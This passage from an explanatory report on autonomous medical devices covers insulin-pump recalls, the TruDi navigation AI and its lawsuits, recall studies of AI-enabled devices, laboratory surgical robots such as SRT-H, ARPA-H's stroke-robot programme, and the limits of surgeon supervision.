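Only one person in the trial had a severe episode of low glucose, and nobody had ketoacidosis. That is reassuring, but the trial covered only about 80 person-years, and one event is too few to show whether automation makes severe episodes rarer. The trial also came five years after the move to class II, so it supports that decision only in hindsight, and it studied a different group from the people with type 1 diabetes for whom FDA first authorised Control-IQ.

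### The recalls of 2024 to 2026

Class I is the FDA's most serious category of recall, although it is the lowest-risk category of device. Several Class I recalls have involved automated insulin systems, and these recalls fall into two broad groups.

In the smaller group, the software could choose the wrong dose. According to FDA, Tandem recalled a version of its pump software in February 2025 because it could misread the glucose trend after a gap in the sensor's signal and give too much or too little insulin. This was a Class I recall, although RegDataLab's *Z-1519-2025* (2025) lists only 63 of the t:slim X2 pumps. FDA's special controls already required tests of what happens when a connection drops, but these evidently did not catch every fault. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026* (2025) lists a Class II recall of 122,958 units, which Tandem began that August over a defect that could cause an unexpected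 automatic correction dose.

The larger group involved insulin that did not reach the patient, and it accounts for most of the reported injuries:

- In 2024, a faulty phone app could make Tandem's t:slim X2 pump shut down. FDA had received reports of 224 injuries by April, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* (2024).
- In late 2025, Tandem corrected a software fault in more than 17,700 of its Mobi pumps that could stop delivery and cut the link to the sensor. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports four serious injuries.
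- In March 2026, Insulet recalled Omnipod 5 pods with torn internal tubing. It had reported 476 serious injuries by mid-April, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026). A separate recall in May, for tears nearer the skin, involved about 7 million pods and 24 serious injuries, as Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* (2026) reports.
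- In November 2026, FDA announced a recall of Mobi pumps that falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin until the user responded. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026).

The companies reported no deaths in the late 2025 and 2026 recalls in this second group. Like the stapler reports, these counts are not rates, so they cannot show whether automation has made insulin treatment more dangerous. Torn tubing is a manufacturing fault, and the May recall also covered Omnipod models without automated dosing.

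Automation can still make such a fault harder to interpret. If insulin leaks out, glucose rises and the controller delivers more, which may also leak. According to the recall text copied by beudamed, the controller does not detect the leak itself. Omnipod 5 may eventually alert the user, but only because automatic delivery has reached its limit and glucose is still high.

### Why the more autonomous device had the easier route

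FDA required a trained team member and an on-site anaesthetist for a sedation machine that could lower the infusion rate by itself but not raise it. It lets people use an insulin controller that raises doses while they sleep, with no clinician present. These rules look inconsistent only if one ignores the other differences between the devices, which matter more than autonomy.

One difference is whose work the machine replaces. Insulin controllers take over calculations that patients and parents otherwise make for themselves, day and night, so even an imperfect controller can improve on the alternative. Sedasys passed a trial in colonoscopy that compared it with nurses giving other drugs, but FDA asked the harder question of whether its users could handle an emergency as safely as the anaesthetists for whom the propofol label was written. There was no trial evidence on that question. The anaesthetists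 also had professional bodies to object on their behalf, whereas few patients want to keep the work of calculating insulin doses. It is hard to know how much this influenced FDA, since its stated reasons were sound on their own.

The two machines also differ in how quickly someone must respond when they fail. A patient who stops breathing under propofol needs help within minutes from someone who can open an airway. Propofol wears off quickly, so stopping the drug helps if someone can keep the patient breathing until then. When an insulin pump stops delivering, the patient usually has hours to notice rising glucose and change the equipment or inject insulin. An insulin overdose is more dangerous, because the insulin keeps working after the pump stops and a sleeping person may not notice their glucose falling.

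A response that is safe in one device can also be harmful in the other. Sedasys could stop the sedative whenever its readings looked bad. The Mobi pumps interrupted insulin delivery when they falsely detected a blockage, and that interruption endangered patients. Regulators therefore cannot treat stopping when in doubt as a general safeguard for autonomous devices.

In the talk *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026), an official in FDA's device centre, warned developers that adding autonomy to a class II device may mean it needs premarket approval (PMA), a harder route to market. Insulin controllers moved to an easier route because FDA could specify what the sensor, pump and software each had to do and test them against it. Sedasys lacked evidence about the people around the machine, which better software alone could not have supplied.

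## AI added to a sinus-surgery navigation system

TruDi, a navigation system for surgery in the nose and sinuses, shows the surgeon on a scan where the tip of an instrument is. Unlike sedation machines and insulin controllers, it does not act on the patient directly, and the surgeon's hand does all the moving. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, launched TruDi in 2018 and added machine learning in 2021, so one can compare the system before and after the change. Reports of malfunctions and injuries rose steeply afterward, but it is unclear whether AI contributed.

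### How the screen shows the instrument's position

Innolitics reproduces the summary that Acclarent gave FDA for the 2023 version. The system works as follows:

1. The surgical team loads a CT or MRI scan of the patient's head.
2. The surgeon registers the scan to the patient, as with the bone-cutting robots. In a method that ENTtoday's *Here Are Some New Advances in Sinus Navigation Systems* (2022) describes, the surgeon does this by tracing the contours of the face with a tracked probe.
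3. A pad creates a weak magnetic field around the head. The field induces a current in a small sensor in the instrument's tip, and the system calculates the tip's position from that current.
4. A second sensor, fixed to the forehead, lets the system correct for head movement.
5. The screen shows the tip as an icon on the scan and updates it ten times a second.

TruDi moves nothing, so it would be at level 0 on the scale by Yang and colleagues, if it counts as a robot at all.

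### What machine learning added

Acclarent (2021) announced two new functions. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the CT scan, and the system alerts the surgeon when a tracked instrument approaches one of them. TruPath calculates the shortest path between two points that does not cross bone. As Acclarent describes them, neither function calculates the position of the instrument's tip. The system still gets that position from magnetic tracking and registration.

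Acclarent presented the software as a "leap forward" but gave no results from patients. It cited user instructions from November 2018, almost three years before the AI launch, to support its claims of consistent accuracy and "pioneering software functionality". It also warned that inaccurate navigation could injure the eye sockets or the central nervous system.

### How a few millimetres can injure a patient

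Thin bone separates the sinuses from the brain above and the eye sockets at the sides. The internal carotid artery, which supplies the brain, runs beside the deepest sinus. If the navigation screen shows the instrument's tip a few millimetres short of the bone when the tip is already touching it, the surgeon may keep pushing. A hole in the skull base can let the fluid around the brain leak through the nose. An injury to the carotid can cause severe bleeding or a clot that leads to a stroke.

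Acclarent's accuracy specification is 2 mm RMS, a type of average that gives extra weight to large errors. If errors scatter evenly in all directions, a system that only just meets this specification will be off by more than 2 mm in about four readings out of ten. TruDi did better in Acclarent's tests, with an average error of 0.55 mm on the bench and 1.2 mm in a simulated operation. Errors in real patients could be larger, for example if the registration is poor or the forehead sensor slips. Surgeons can check the position on the screen by touching a known landmark and looking through an endoscope, but this is harder in places the endoscope doesn't show.

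The AI functions could introduce new errors. If TruSeg placed the edge of a structure too far away, the alert would come too late even if the tip's position was correct. A surgeon who relies on the alerts might also assume that the tip is safe when there is no alert, which is a form of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong).

Ordinary software can also show an instrument's tip in the wrong place. In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using TruDi with certain curettes (scraping instruments) until they had installed new software, because the screen was showing the tip in the wrong position. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 units, lists fluid leaks, impaired vision and skull base damage as possible harms, and gives the cause as "Software Design Change". It does not mention AI, so the fault may not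 have involved machine learning.

### The reports and the two lawsuits

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a February 2026 investigation, compares the reports FDA received about TruDi before and after its AI launch. FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in TruDi's first three years or so, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after the launch.

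According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong locations for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain, another had a punctured skull base, and two had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough had one in May 2023, according to AI Incident Database's *Donna Fernihough*. In this operation, the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Each patient alleges that TruDi's AI contributed to a carotid injury. According to one of the suits, the product was "arguably safer" before the AI changes. Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI partly as a marketing tool and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters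 could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the evidence confidential.

The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are weaker evidence about the device than two injuries under different surgeons would be. He was also a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi.

Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024. Integra replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. The summary for the 2020 version, which Innolitics also reproduces, names Biosense Webster (Israel) as the manufacturer.

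Acclarent won an early procedural ruling. Before suing, Ralph had asked a court to make the company give evidence under oath, and the trial judge agreed. In the Texas Court of Appeals' *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024), the appeal judges told the trial court to reverse that order because Ralph had not shown why the step was necessary, according to HarrisMartin's *Texas Appeals Court Denies Petition for Pre-Suit Deposition in Device Case*. The appeal judges did not decide whether TruDi was at fault, and both suits were continuing when Reuters published its investigation.

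### Did AI cause the rise?

The counts work out at fewer than three reports a year before AI and about 25 a year afterwards, roughly a ninefold increase. There are several possible explanations besides AI:

- **More use.** The counts do not include the number of operations. TruDi was a new product in 2018, so surgeons may have used it much more often in later years.
- **Riskier operations.** FDA cleared the first Acclarent system for sinus procedures. In January 2020 it cleared the second version for skull base surgery as well, where a position error is more dangerous.
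- **More reporting.** Staff may report more readily once they have heard of a problem or a lawsuit. FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.
- **Other software faults.** The curette recall shows that an update can affect the displayed position, whether or not it involves AI.

The type of error alleged is also a reason for doubt, because most of the reports describe a wrong instrument position, which neither AI function was designed to calculate. The AI could still be involved indirectly, for instance if the update that introduced it disturbed the tracking software. Surgeons may also have reported a "wrong position" when the tip was shown in the right place but a label or suggested path was wrong.

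Integra is therefore right that the reports do not prove a causal link, but they do not show that the AI is safe either. A ninefold rise, with most of the injuries attributed to the same kind of error, is a good reason to investigate.

A randomised trial would be a poor way to answer the question, because strokes in sinus surgery are rare. If a serious injury occurred in 1 operation in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a doubling. Investigators could more easily test the old and new software on the same model heads and compare the displayed positions with the true ones. They could also reconstruct each injury from scans taken after surgery and any data the system stored. To compare injury rates, they would need to know how many operations used each software version and whether the surgeon was using the AI functions.

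### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Reports about other AI-enabled devices are just as hard to interpret. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, but only 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. If the company's assessment is right, the number of reports can differ greatly from the number of AI errors.

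Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a company must have identified a problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). It counted every pairing of a device with a recall number, so one fault could count more than once. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, lost or delayed function for 44, and physical or biochemical hazards, which are unlikely to be failures of an algorithm, for 27.

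The researchers also used FDA's public summaries to check whether each device had been validated on existing patient data, in a prospective trial, or not at all. They then adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty:

| Characteristic | Odds of any recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No reported clinical validation | 2.8 times as high | 1.6 to 4.7 |
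| Publicly traded manufacturer | 5.9 times as high | 2.4 to 14.6 |

The first result suggests that clinical testing catches faults before a device goes on sale, but untested devices may just be of a different kind, such as large scanners with one AI feature and many other parts that can fail. The second result may reflect commercial pressure to launch quickly, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest. Public companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault.

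The study's best-known finding is easy to misread. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the figure in an earlier study of all 510(k) devices. This does not mean that companies recall AI-enabled devices twice as often. It means that a larger share of the recalls came early, and part of the reason may be that many of the devices were new. A device cleared in 2023 could not have had a recall in its fifth year by November 2024. The study also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show that adding AI makes a recall more likely. (The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.)

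The study therefore supports asking for clinical evidence more strongly than it supports treating AI as a hazard in itself.

### Clearing an AI function against a predicate without one

Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that most makers of AI-enabled devices do not have to test them on patients because they can cite an older device that had no AI. The 510(k) review allows this because it starts from what a device is for. FDA cleared TruDi to "support navigation of instruments to targeted anatomy", which describes both a plain display and one with automatic labels and a suggested path.

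The result then depends on how broadly the reviewer frames the safety question, as with the hypothetical self-halting cutter. A plain display and a device with automatic labels must both show the anatomy correctly, but only the device with labels can mislabel structures in patients with unusual anatomy or previous surgery.

A comparison with a predicate may reveal little about a device's AI, as TruDi's third version shows. FDA cleared it in July 2023 with the second version as its predicate, which FDA had cleared 20 months before Acclarent launched the AI functions. In its summary, Acclarent described the tracking technology, accuracy specification and main feature as the "same". The changes included manual editing of the segmentation and a three-dimensional view of the path to the target, which look like extensions of TruSeg and TruPath, but the company did not mention machine learning.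 It tested location accuracy, software functions and electrical safety, and tested the system in a simulated operation, but submitted no clinical data. FDA decided the application, a Special 510(k), in 28 days, according to 510k Database's *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)* (2026).

The summaries for the second and third versions do not show how the original AI package reached the market in 2021. The package may have had a separate clearance, or Acclarent may have decided that it did not need one, since a company must file a new 510(k) only for significant changes.

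A newer version does not have to be more accurate than the last one either. In simulated use, the average error was 0.63 mm for Acclarent's first system and 1.1 mm for its second. FDA accepted the larger error, and Acclarent could also cite the 1.79 mm error of its other predicate, a competitor's system. This was before the AI launch, and the tests may not have been equally difficult, but a buyer could not have assumed that the later version was more precise.

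Everhart doubts that FDA's traditional approach can ensure that AI-enabled devices are safe and effective. A health department spokesman told Reuters that FDA applies the same rigorous standards to them as to any other product. Both could be right, because comparing a device with an older one may be too weak a test of a function the older one lacked. FDA may also have less capacity to look beyond that comparison. Current and former staff said about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its key units left or lost their jobs in early 2025, although the department says it is still recruiting.

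Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest requiring prospective testing, or granting clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data. The second option would suit a product like TruDi. Acclarent could still have launched its AI functions quickly, but it would have had to collect data on how they performed in patients to keep them on the market.

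## Laboratory robots that carry out surgical steps unaided

AquaBeam and TSolution One, unlike TruDi, move by themselves, but only along a path fixed in advance. Some research robots choose each movement as soft tissue stretches and shifts in front of the camera. These robots are far from routine clinical use, and almost everything known about them comes from tests on animals and animal organs.

### STAR and the sewing of bowel

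The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an early landmark, stitched a pig's small intestine in 2016. Strickland's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reports that it did this better than human surgeons given the same task, although the people supervising it occasionally reached in to help. In 2022 the STAR team reported a keyhole operation on a live pig, again under supervision, which ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* describes.

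STAR also needed a lot of preparation. It worked on specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. Its endoscope tracked fluorescent markers in three dimensions, and engineers had hand-coded the rules for moving from one stage to the next. This approach is sensible for automating one repetitive task, but it helps little when the anatomy differs from what the engineers expected.

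### How SRT-H clips and cuts

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, some of whom had worked on STAR, then built a robot that learns from recorded examples. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on part of a gallbladder removal in *SRT-H*. SRT-H stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, and a transformer is the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. The software runs on a research version of the remotely operated da Vinci robot.

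The cystic duct drains bile from the gallbladder, and the cystic artery supplies it with blood. The surgeon frees both from the surrounding tissue, closes each with clips, cuts between the clips and takes the gallbladder out. SRT-H does only the clipping and cutting, so headlines saying it performed a full operation were wrong.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this step into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips and makes one cut on each of two tubes, returning to a starting position after each action. Each return counts as a task, so there are eight tasks per tube.

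*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, explains how two models share the work:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level model takes the five most recent endoscope images and chooses the next task in words, such as "place second clip on left tube".
2. It also decides whether the instruments are out of position. If they are, it picks one of 18 kinds of corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right.
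3. The low-level model receives either the task or the correction, never both.
4. It combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from two cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.
5. When the robot needs a new clip or a different tool, it pauses and a person makes the change.

Because the instructions are in words, a surgeon can overrule the high-level model by speaking. Cosmos gives the example "move the left arm a bit to the left". The team also used such corrections to train the high-level model further.

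### Thousands of demonstrations on 34 organs

The training data contain about 18,000 demonstrations, but these come from only 34 pig gallbladders, an average of more than 500 per organ. The data therefore cover less anatomical variation than the number of demonstrations suggests. The researchers reused each organ by practising with clips that did not lock and closing the scissors only partway until the last repetition.

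Two research assistants without clinical roles, trained by a surgical resident, recorded the demonstrations the robot learned from, and one of them recorded about 94%. Axel Krieger, who leads the work, gave a different account in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), saying that the robot learns by watching expert surgeons. The demonstrators' background probably matters little for placing a clip, but it matters more for judging whether a tube is safe to cut, which the recordings were not designed to teach.

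More than a quarter of the demonstrations show recoveries. The researchers deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place, such as beside the duct, and recorded how to get back on target. The team's project page, *SRT-H (2025)*, explains that they did this because small errors add up in a long procedure, where each task depends on the one before. For all 17 tasks to succeed in 95% of operations, each would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time, and it is easier to build a robot that recovers from a missed grasp than one that never misses.

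### Eight gallbladders out of eight

Kim and colleagues then tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. The number of self-corrections below comes from ZME Science, the time from Mezha's *Robots could start performing surgeries on humans within 10 years*, and the accuracy figures and comparison with a surgeon from *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*.

| Measure | Result |
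|---|---|
| Gallbladders with all 17 tasks completed | 8 of 8 |
| Self-corrections per procedure | 6 on average |
| Time per procedure | Just over 5 minutes |
| Next task chosen correctly | 97% |
| Need for a correction judged correctly | 95% |
| Right corrective instruction chosen | 70% |
| Speed | About 41% slower than one expert surgeon |

The corrections were often necessary. In one video, the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, and a corrective instruction moves it back to one. The robot also worked when the researchers changed its starting position or added a blood-like dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*.

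With a 3% error rate in choosing the next task, SRT-H would complete all 17 tasks only about 60% of the time if every wrong choice ruined the operation. It did better than that, probably because the model chooses again three seconds later and a wrong choice usually does little harm in between. Some errors cannot be corrected, however. A surgeon can add another clip after a bad one but cannot undo a cut to the duct.

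The comparison with a surgeon is weak evidence for or against the robot. It involved only one surgeon, and the instruments made the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so that robot and surgeon could work on the same organs. SRT-H moved its instruments less than the surgeon did, and more smoothly. Krieger said the team deliberately ran it slowly so that somebody could intervene. Neither speed nor smoothness shows how often a patient would be harmed.

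The organs were also easier to operate on than patients. They did not bleed or move with breathing, a third robotic arm held them still, and people had already dissected the two tubes so that both were clearly visible. The researchers left about 10% of organs out of the training data because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. If they chose the eight test organs in the same way, the result applies only to normal anatomy.

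The most feared error in gallbladder surgery is an injury to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. It typically happens when a surgeon mistakes that duct for the cystic duct. In the SRT-H test, people had decided which tubes to cut before the robot started, which limits what the result shows more than the absence of bleeding does. The robot's instructions refer only to a "left tube" and a "right tube", and none of the 17 tasks is to stop because the anatomy looks wrong.

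### What eight successes can prove

If SRT-H failed in 31% of gallbladders, its chance of eight successes in a row would be 0.69^8, or about 5%. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would give the observed result less than a 5% chance, so eight successes rule out failure rates above 31% but no lower ones. In general, *n* successes without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

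| Cases in a row without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 115 | 2.6% |
| About 600 | 0.5% |
| About 1,000 | 0.3% |

Surgeons commonly put the rate of bile duct injury in keyhole gallbladder removal at around 3 to 5 per 1,000 operations, although estimates vary. The robot would need to perform about 600 operations without an injury to rule out a rate above 5 per 1,000, or about 950 if one injury occurred.

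Even that would only show that the robot is not much worse than surgeons. A randomised trial would need roughly 9,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the risk, from 5 to 2.5 per 1,000.

The eight successes and the injury rate also measure different things. A robot can fail at its task without harming the patient, for example by missing the duct and handing over to a surgeon. It can also complete all 17 tasks and seriously injure the patient, if the duct it clips and cuts is the wrong one. A useful trial would therefore count unfinished steps, takeovers by the surgeon and injuries separately. Unfinished steps and takeovers are common enough to measure in a few dozen patients.

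Regulators do not usually require 600 patients. TSolution One's knee trial had no listed complications in 115 patients, but a rate of 2.6% remains plausible. Trials of simpler tools leave similar uncertainty, but when a surgeon makes the decisions, long experience with similar operations gives some idea of how often those decisions go wrong. Nobody has that experience with a robot's decisions, so more of the evidence has to come from the robot's own trial. FDA has not said how much more, and its draft guidance excludes autonomous systems.

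Krieger calls the work "a proof of concept", which seems right. In July 2025 he said the next step was to operate on live pigs, followed by a first study in humans, always with a surgeon supervising. There seems to be no published report yet of SRT-H operating on a live animal or a patient.

### Live rabbits in 2026

Another group, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), used live animals to test a robot that learns from surgeons. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, they attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. They trained a model on the recordings and used it to control two robotic arms that operated on four other rabbits.

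The robot completed the task in three of the four rabbits. Each time, it grasped and lifted the appendix, brought in the second instrument and cut with electric current, without the surgeon touching the instruments. This took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot as it took over, before it reached any tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

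This is an advance over tests on dead tissue, particularly because the robot controlled the cutting current. But if the fourth case counts as a failure, three successes in four cases are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 75%.

The robot was also less independent than SRT-H, because the surgeon pressed a key to move it from one phase to the next. Yee and colleagues had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but with the endoscope they used in the live animals, its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time. They attribute this to the change in how the images looked. SRT-H's high-level model does a similar job and was 97% accurate, but it was tested in the laboratory that produced its training images. Its accuracy might be much lower in a hospital with a different endoscope.

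Yee and colleagues compared several versions of their model, letting more or less of its image-recognition network adapt to the demonstrations. The more of the network they let adapt, the more closely the model's predicted movements matched the surgeon's recorded ones. The share of simulated operations in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point also rose, from 6% to 69%. They ran only 16 simulated operations for each version, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A regulator who accepted agreement with recorded surgeons as evidence of safety would therefore have preferred the most dangerous version.

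Autonomy has advanced furthest in tasks where mistakes do the least harm. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera throughout complete operations in living subjects. The surgeon's view was better than with a human assistant, and the work felt less demanding. If the camera points the wrong way, the surgeon can wait or move it. Krieger expects robots to start handling suction and holding tissue over the next few years, well before they clip and cut in routine gallbladder surgery.

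### A US programme for stroke robots

A robot that operates on gallbladders has to compete with surgeons who already do the operation well. But many patients with certain kinds of stroke never reach a specialist, so an autonomous robot could save lives even if it were worse than the specialist.

In these strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. The best treatment is thrombectomy, the removal of the clot. A specialist usually enters an artery in the groin or wrist, guides a thin wire and a flexible tube (a catheter) up through the neck under live X-ray, and pulls the clot out with a wire mesh or suction. Brain tissue dies while the artery stays blocked, so treatment is urgent.

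In August 2026, the US health research agency ARPA-H named seven teams for its Autonomous Interventions and Robotics programme, with up to $175.3 million over five years. It gives these reasons for the programme:

- Only about 12% of the people who need a thrombectomy receive one.
- Half of Americans are more than an hour from an advanced care centre.
- Every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability and about $10,000 in healthcare costs.

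If the last figure stayed constant over a longer delay, a patient would lose almost eight months of healthy life to an hour's journey. These figures come from the agency and support its own programme, but the problem is real.

Five of the teams work on robots that travel through blood vessels:

| Team | Approach |
|---|---|
| Siemens Healthineers | Adapted commercial parts, X-ray imaging and software that learns to navigate partly by trial and error |
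| Philips | A catheter that bends by fluid pressure, with software that learns from demonstrations |
| Magnendo | A robot-held magnet outside the body that steers a guidewire |
| University of California, San Diego | A soft robot that grows forward through the vessel |
| Kitware | A simulator for testing the other four |

Siemens Healthineers can receive up to $31.1 million from ARPA-H, according to DAIC's *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Funding to Develop Remote Endovascular Robotics* (2026), and Philips can receive up to $33.7 million, according to Pennic's *Philips Wins $33.7M ARPA-H Award to Scale Autonomous Robotic Thrombectomy* (2026). The third recipient can receive up to $32 million (Magnendo, 2026). Stryker, which makes Mako, is a partner in the Siemens project, MedTech Dive reports.

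The other two teams are building microrobots. Stanford University is developing a magnetic device that would break up and remove clots without a wire. The University of California, Berkeley, is working on a crawling robot about the size of a pen cap that would take tissue samples from the sinuses and relieve pressure in the brain, so the $175.3 million also funds work on uses other than stroke.

### When the alternative is no treatment

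Suppose, for illustration, that 45 of every 100 patients recover their independence after a thrombectomy by a specialist, 35 after one by a robot, and 25 without the procedure. Using the robot would mean that 10 fewer patients in every 100 recover their independence in a hospital with a specialist on duty, but 10 more in a hospital that could not otherwise offer thrombectomy in time.

Evidence would also be easier to get, because the benefit is large and common, whereas bile duct injuries are rare. With these invented figures, a trial would need about 330 patients in each group to show that the robot beats no thrombectomy, compared with 9,400 for the gallbladder robot. Researchers could justify such a trial only where patients had no access to a specialist in time.

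A regulator could approve the robot only for hospitals without a specialist. FDA did the opposite with Sedasys, allowing it only where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. Requiring a specialist on site would remove most of the reason for having a stroke robot.

There are good objections to the access argument, though. Without a robot, many patients would still get a thrombectomy, but later, after a transfer, and a robot that is better than no treatment may not be better than a specialist two hours away. Even with a robot to steer the catheter, staff must recognise the stroke, scan the brain, enter the artery and deal with bleeding if the vessel tears. A small hospital that lacks a specialist may lack some of these people as well.

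Access is also an argument for robots that a specialist controls from a distance, which need little autonomy. Philips plans remote assistance alongside automation. But remote control involves a delay between the surgeon's hand and the robot. At UC San Diego, surgeons have operated on live animals through remotely controlled humanoid robots, and researchers there are still trying to shorten that delay as they explore operations over longer distances. An autonomous robot could keep working through a delay and would not need an available specialist at the other end. But if remote control works well enough, the case for full autonomy becomes much weaker.

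The argument is weaker for gallbladder surgery. Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. But most gallbladder operations can wait for a surgeon, and Krieger wants a surgeon to supervise SRT-H every time. Since each operation would still occupy a surgeon, the robot may make the work less tiring, but it would not let hospitals without surgeons perform the surgery.

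### How far catheters can steer themselves

Doctors still steer the CorPath GRX catheter robot by joystick, and researchers have tested self-steering catheters mostly in simulators and artificial vessels.

Part of the difficulty is mechanical. The doctor pushes and twists one end of a wire more than a metre long, and friction and slack in the curves can make the tip lag or jump. An ordinary X-ray image is flat, so it does not directly show whether the tip points towards or away from the viewer. A wrong push can tear an artery in the brain. Magnendo, Philips and the San Diego team are all changing how the tip moves as well as the software, which suggests they do not think better software will be enough.

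Kitware's simulator could help provide enough trials, since a computer can run thousands of simulated thrombectomies overnight. ARPA-H says its data and software will be public and will simplify the regulatory path for other companies. But 600 simulated cases without a failure put a limit only on the failure rate in the simulator, and the rate in patients could be much higher if real vessels behave differently. Yee and colleagues used their own simulator only to choose between versions of their model, because they consider the transfer from simulated to real soft tissue unreliable.

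ARPA-H has set a cautious schedule. Teams must demonstrate autonomous functions on the bench or in a biological model after 24 months, and fully autonomous procedures in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months. A team could therefore meet every target and reach the summer of 2031 without having treated a patient.

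## Can a supervising clinician step in?

Regulators often let a medical machine act by itself because a person supervises it. The FDA required PROCEPT to train doctors to override or stop its waterjet, and European law will require human oversight of high-risk AI. Lee and colleagues describe the surgeon as the main safeguard for robots at levels 2 and 3. Whether supervision protects the patient depends on what the supervisor does and how quickly the machine can cause harm.

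### What counts as supervision

The word covers at least three arrangements:

| Form | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Checks a plan or step before the machine carries it out | A surgeon accepts or moves the landmarks that HYDROS proposes |
| Interruption | Watches the machine and can stop it | A surgeon watches TSolution One mill bone, with a stop button in hand |
| Named responsibility | Answers for the result but isn't watching | A doctor has prescribed an insulin controller that adjusts doses overnight |

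Many devices combine them. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) uses the term "supervised autonomy" for an arrangement in which a surgeon gives high-level commands and oversees the robot as it carries them out.

*On Healthcare Robots* (2021) disputes Yang and colleagues' assumption that oversight shrinks as autonomy grows. It argues that staff still have to prepare and position the patient, set up the robot, and choose its task and path. That is true, but nearly all of this work comes before the robot moves, so it can prevent an error but doesn't help once one is under way.

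In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, every participant wanted the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot operated, and participants expected the surgeon to intervene if necessary. A hospital can easily ensure that the surgeon is present, but timely intervention is much harder to guarantee.

### Seconds and millimetres

When a robot goes wrong during an operation, the surgeon has to get through five steps:

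1. Notice the error. A cutter that jumps sideways is obvious, but a bone cut that is one degree off is not.
2. Understand it. Some movements look odd but are part of the plan.
3. Decide what to do. Stopping can be dangerous too, for instance when a stapler is halfway across a blood vessel.
4. Take over, usually by pressing a button or picking up the instruments.
5. Repair the damage, which is sometimes impossible.

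Suppose a robot is cutting at 2 mm per second when it veers off its path, straight towards a nerve 4 mm away. The surgeon cannot see the deviation until it reaches 1 mm. The times below are assumed and fairly generous to the surgeon, who is watching closely with a thumb on the button.

| Step | Time | Distance off the path by the end |
|---|---|---|
| The deviation becomes visible | 0.5 s | 1.0 mm |
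| The surgeon notices | 1.0 s | 3.0 mm |
| The surgeon understands | 1.0 s | 5.0 mm |
| The surgeon decides | 0.5 s | 6.0 mm |
| The surgeon presses the button | 0.3 s | 6.6 mm |
| The cutter stops | 0.2 s | 7.0 mm |

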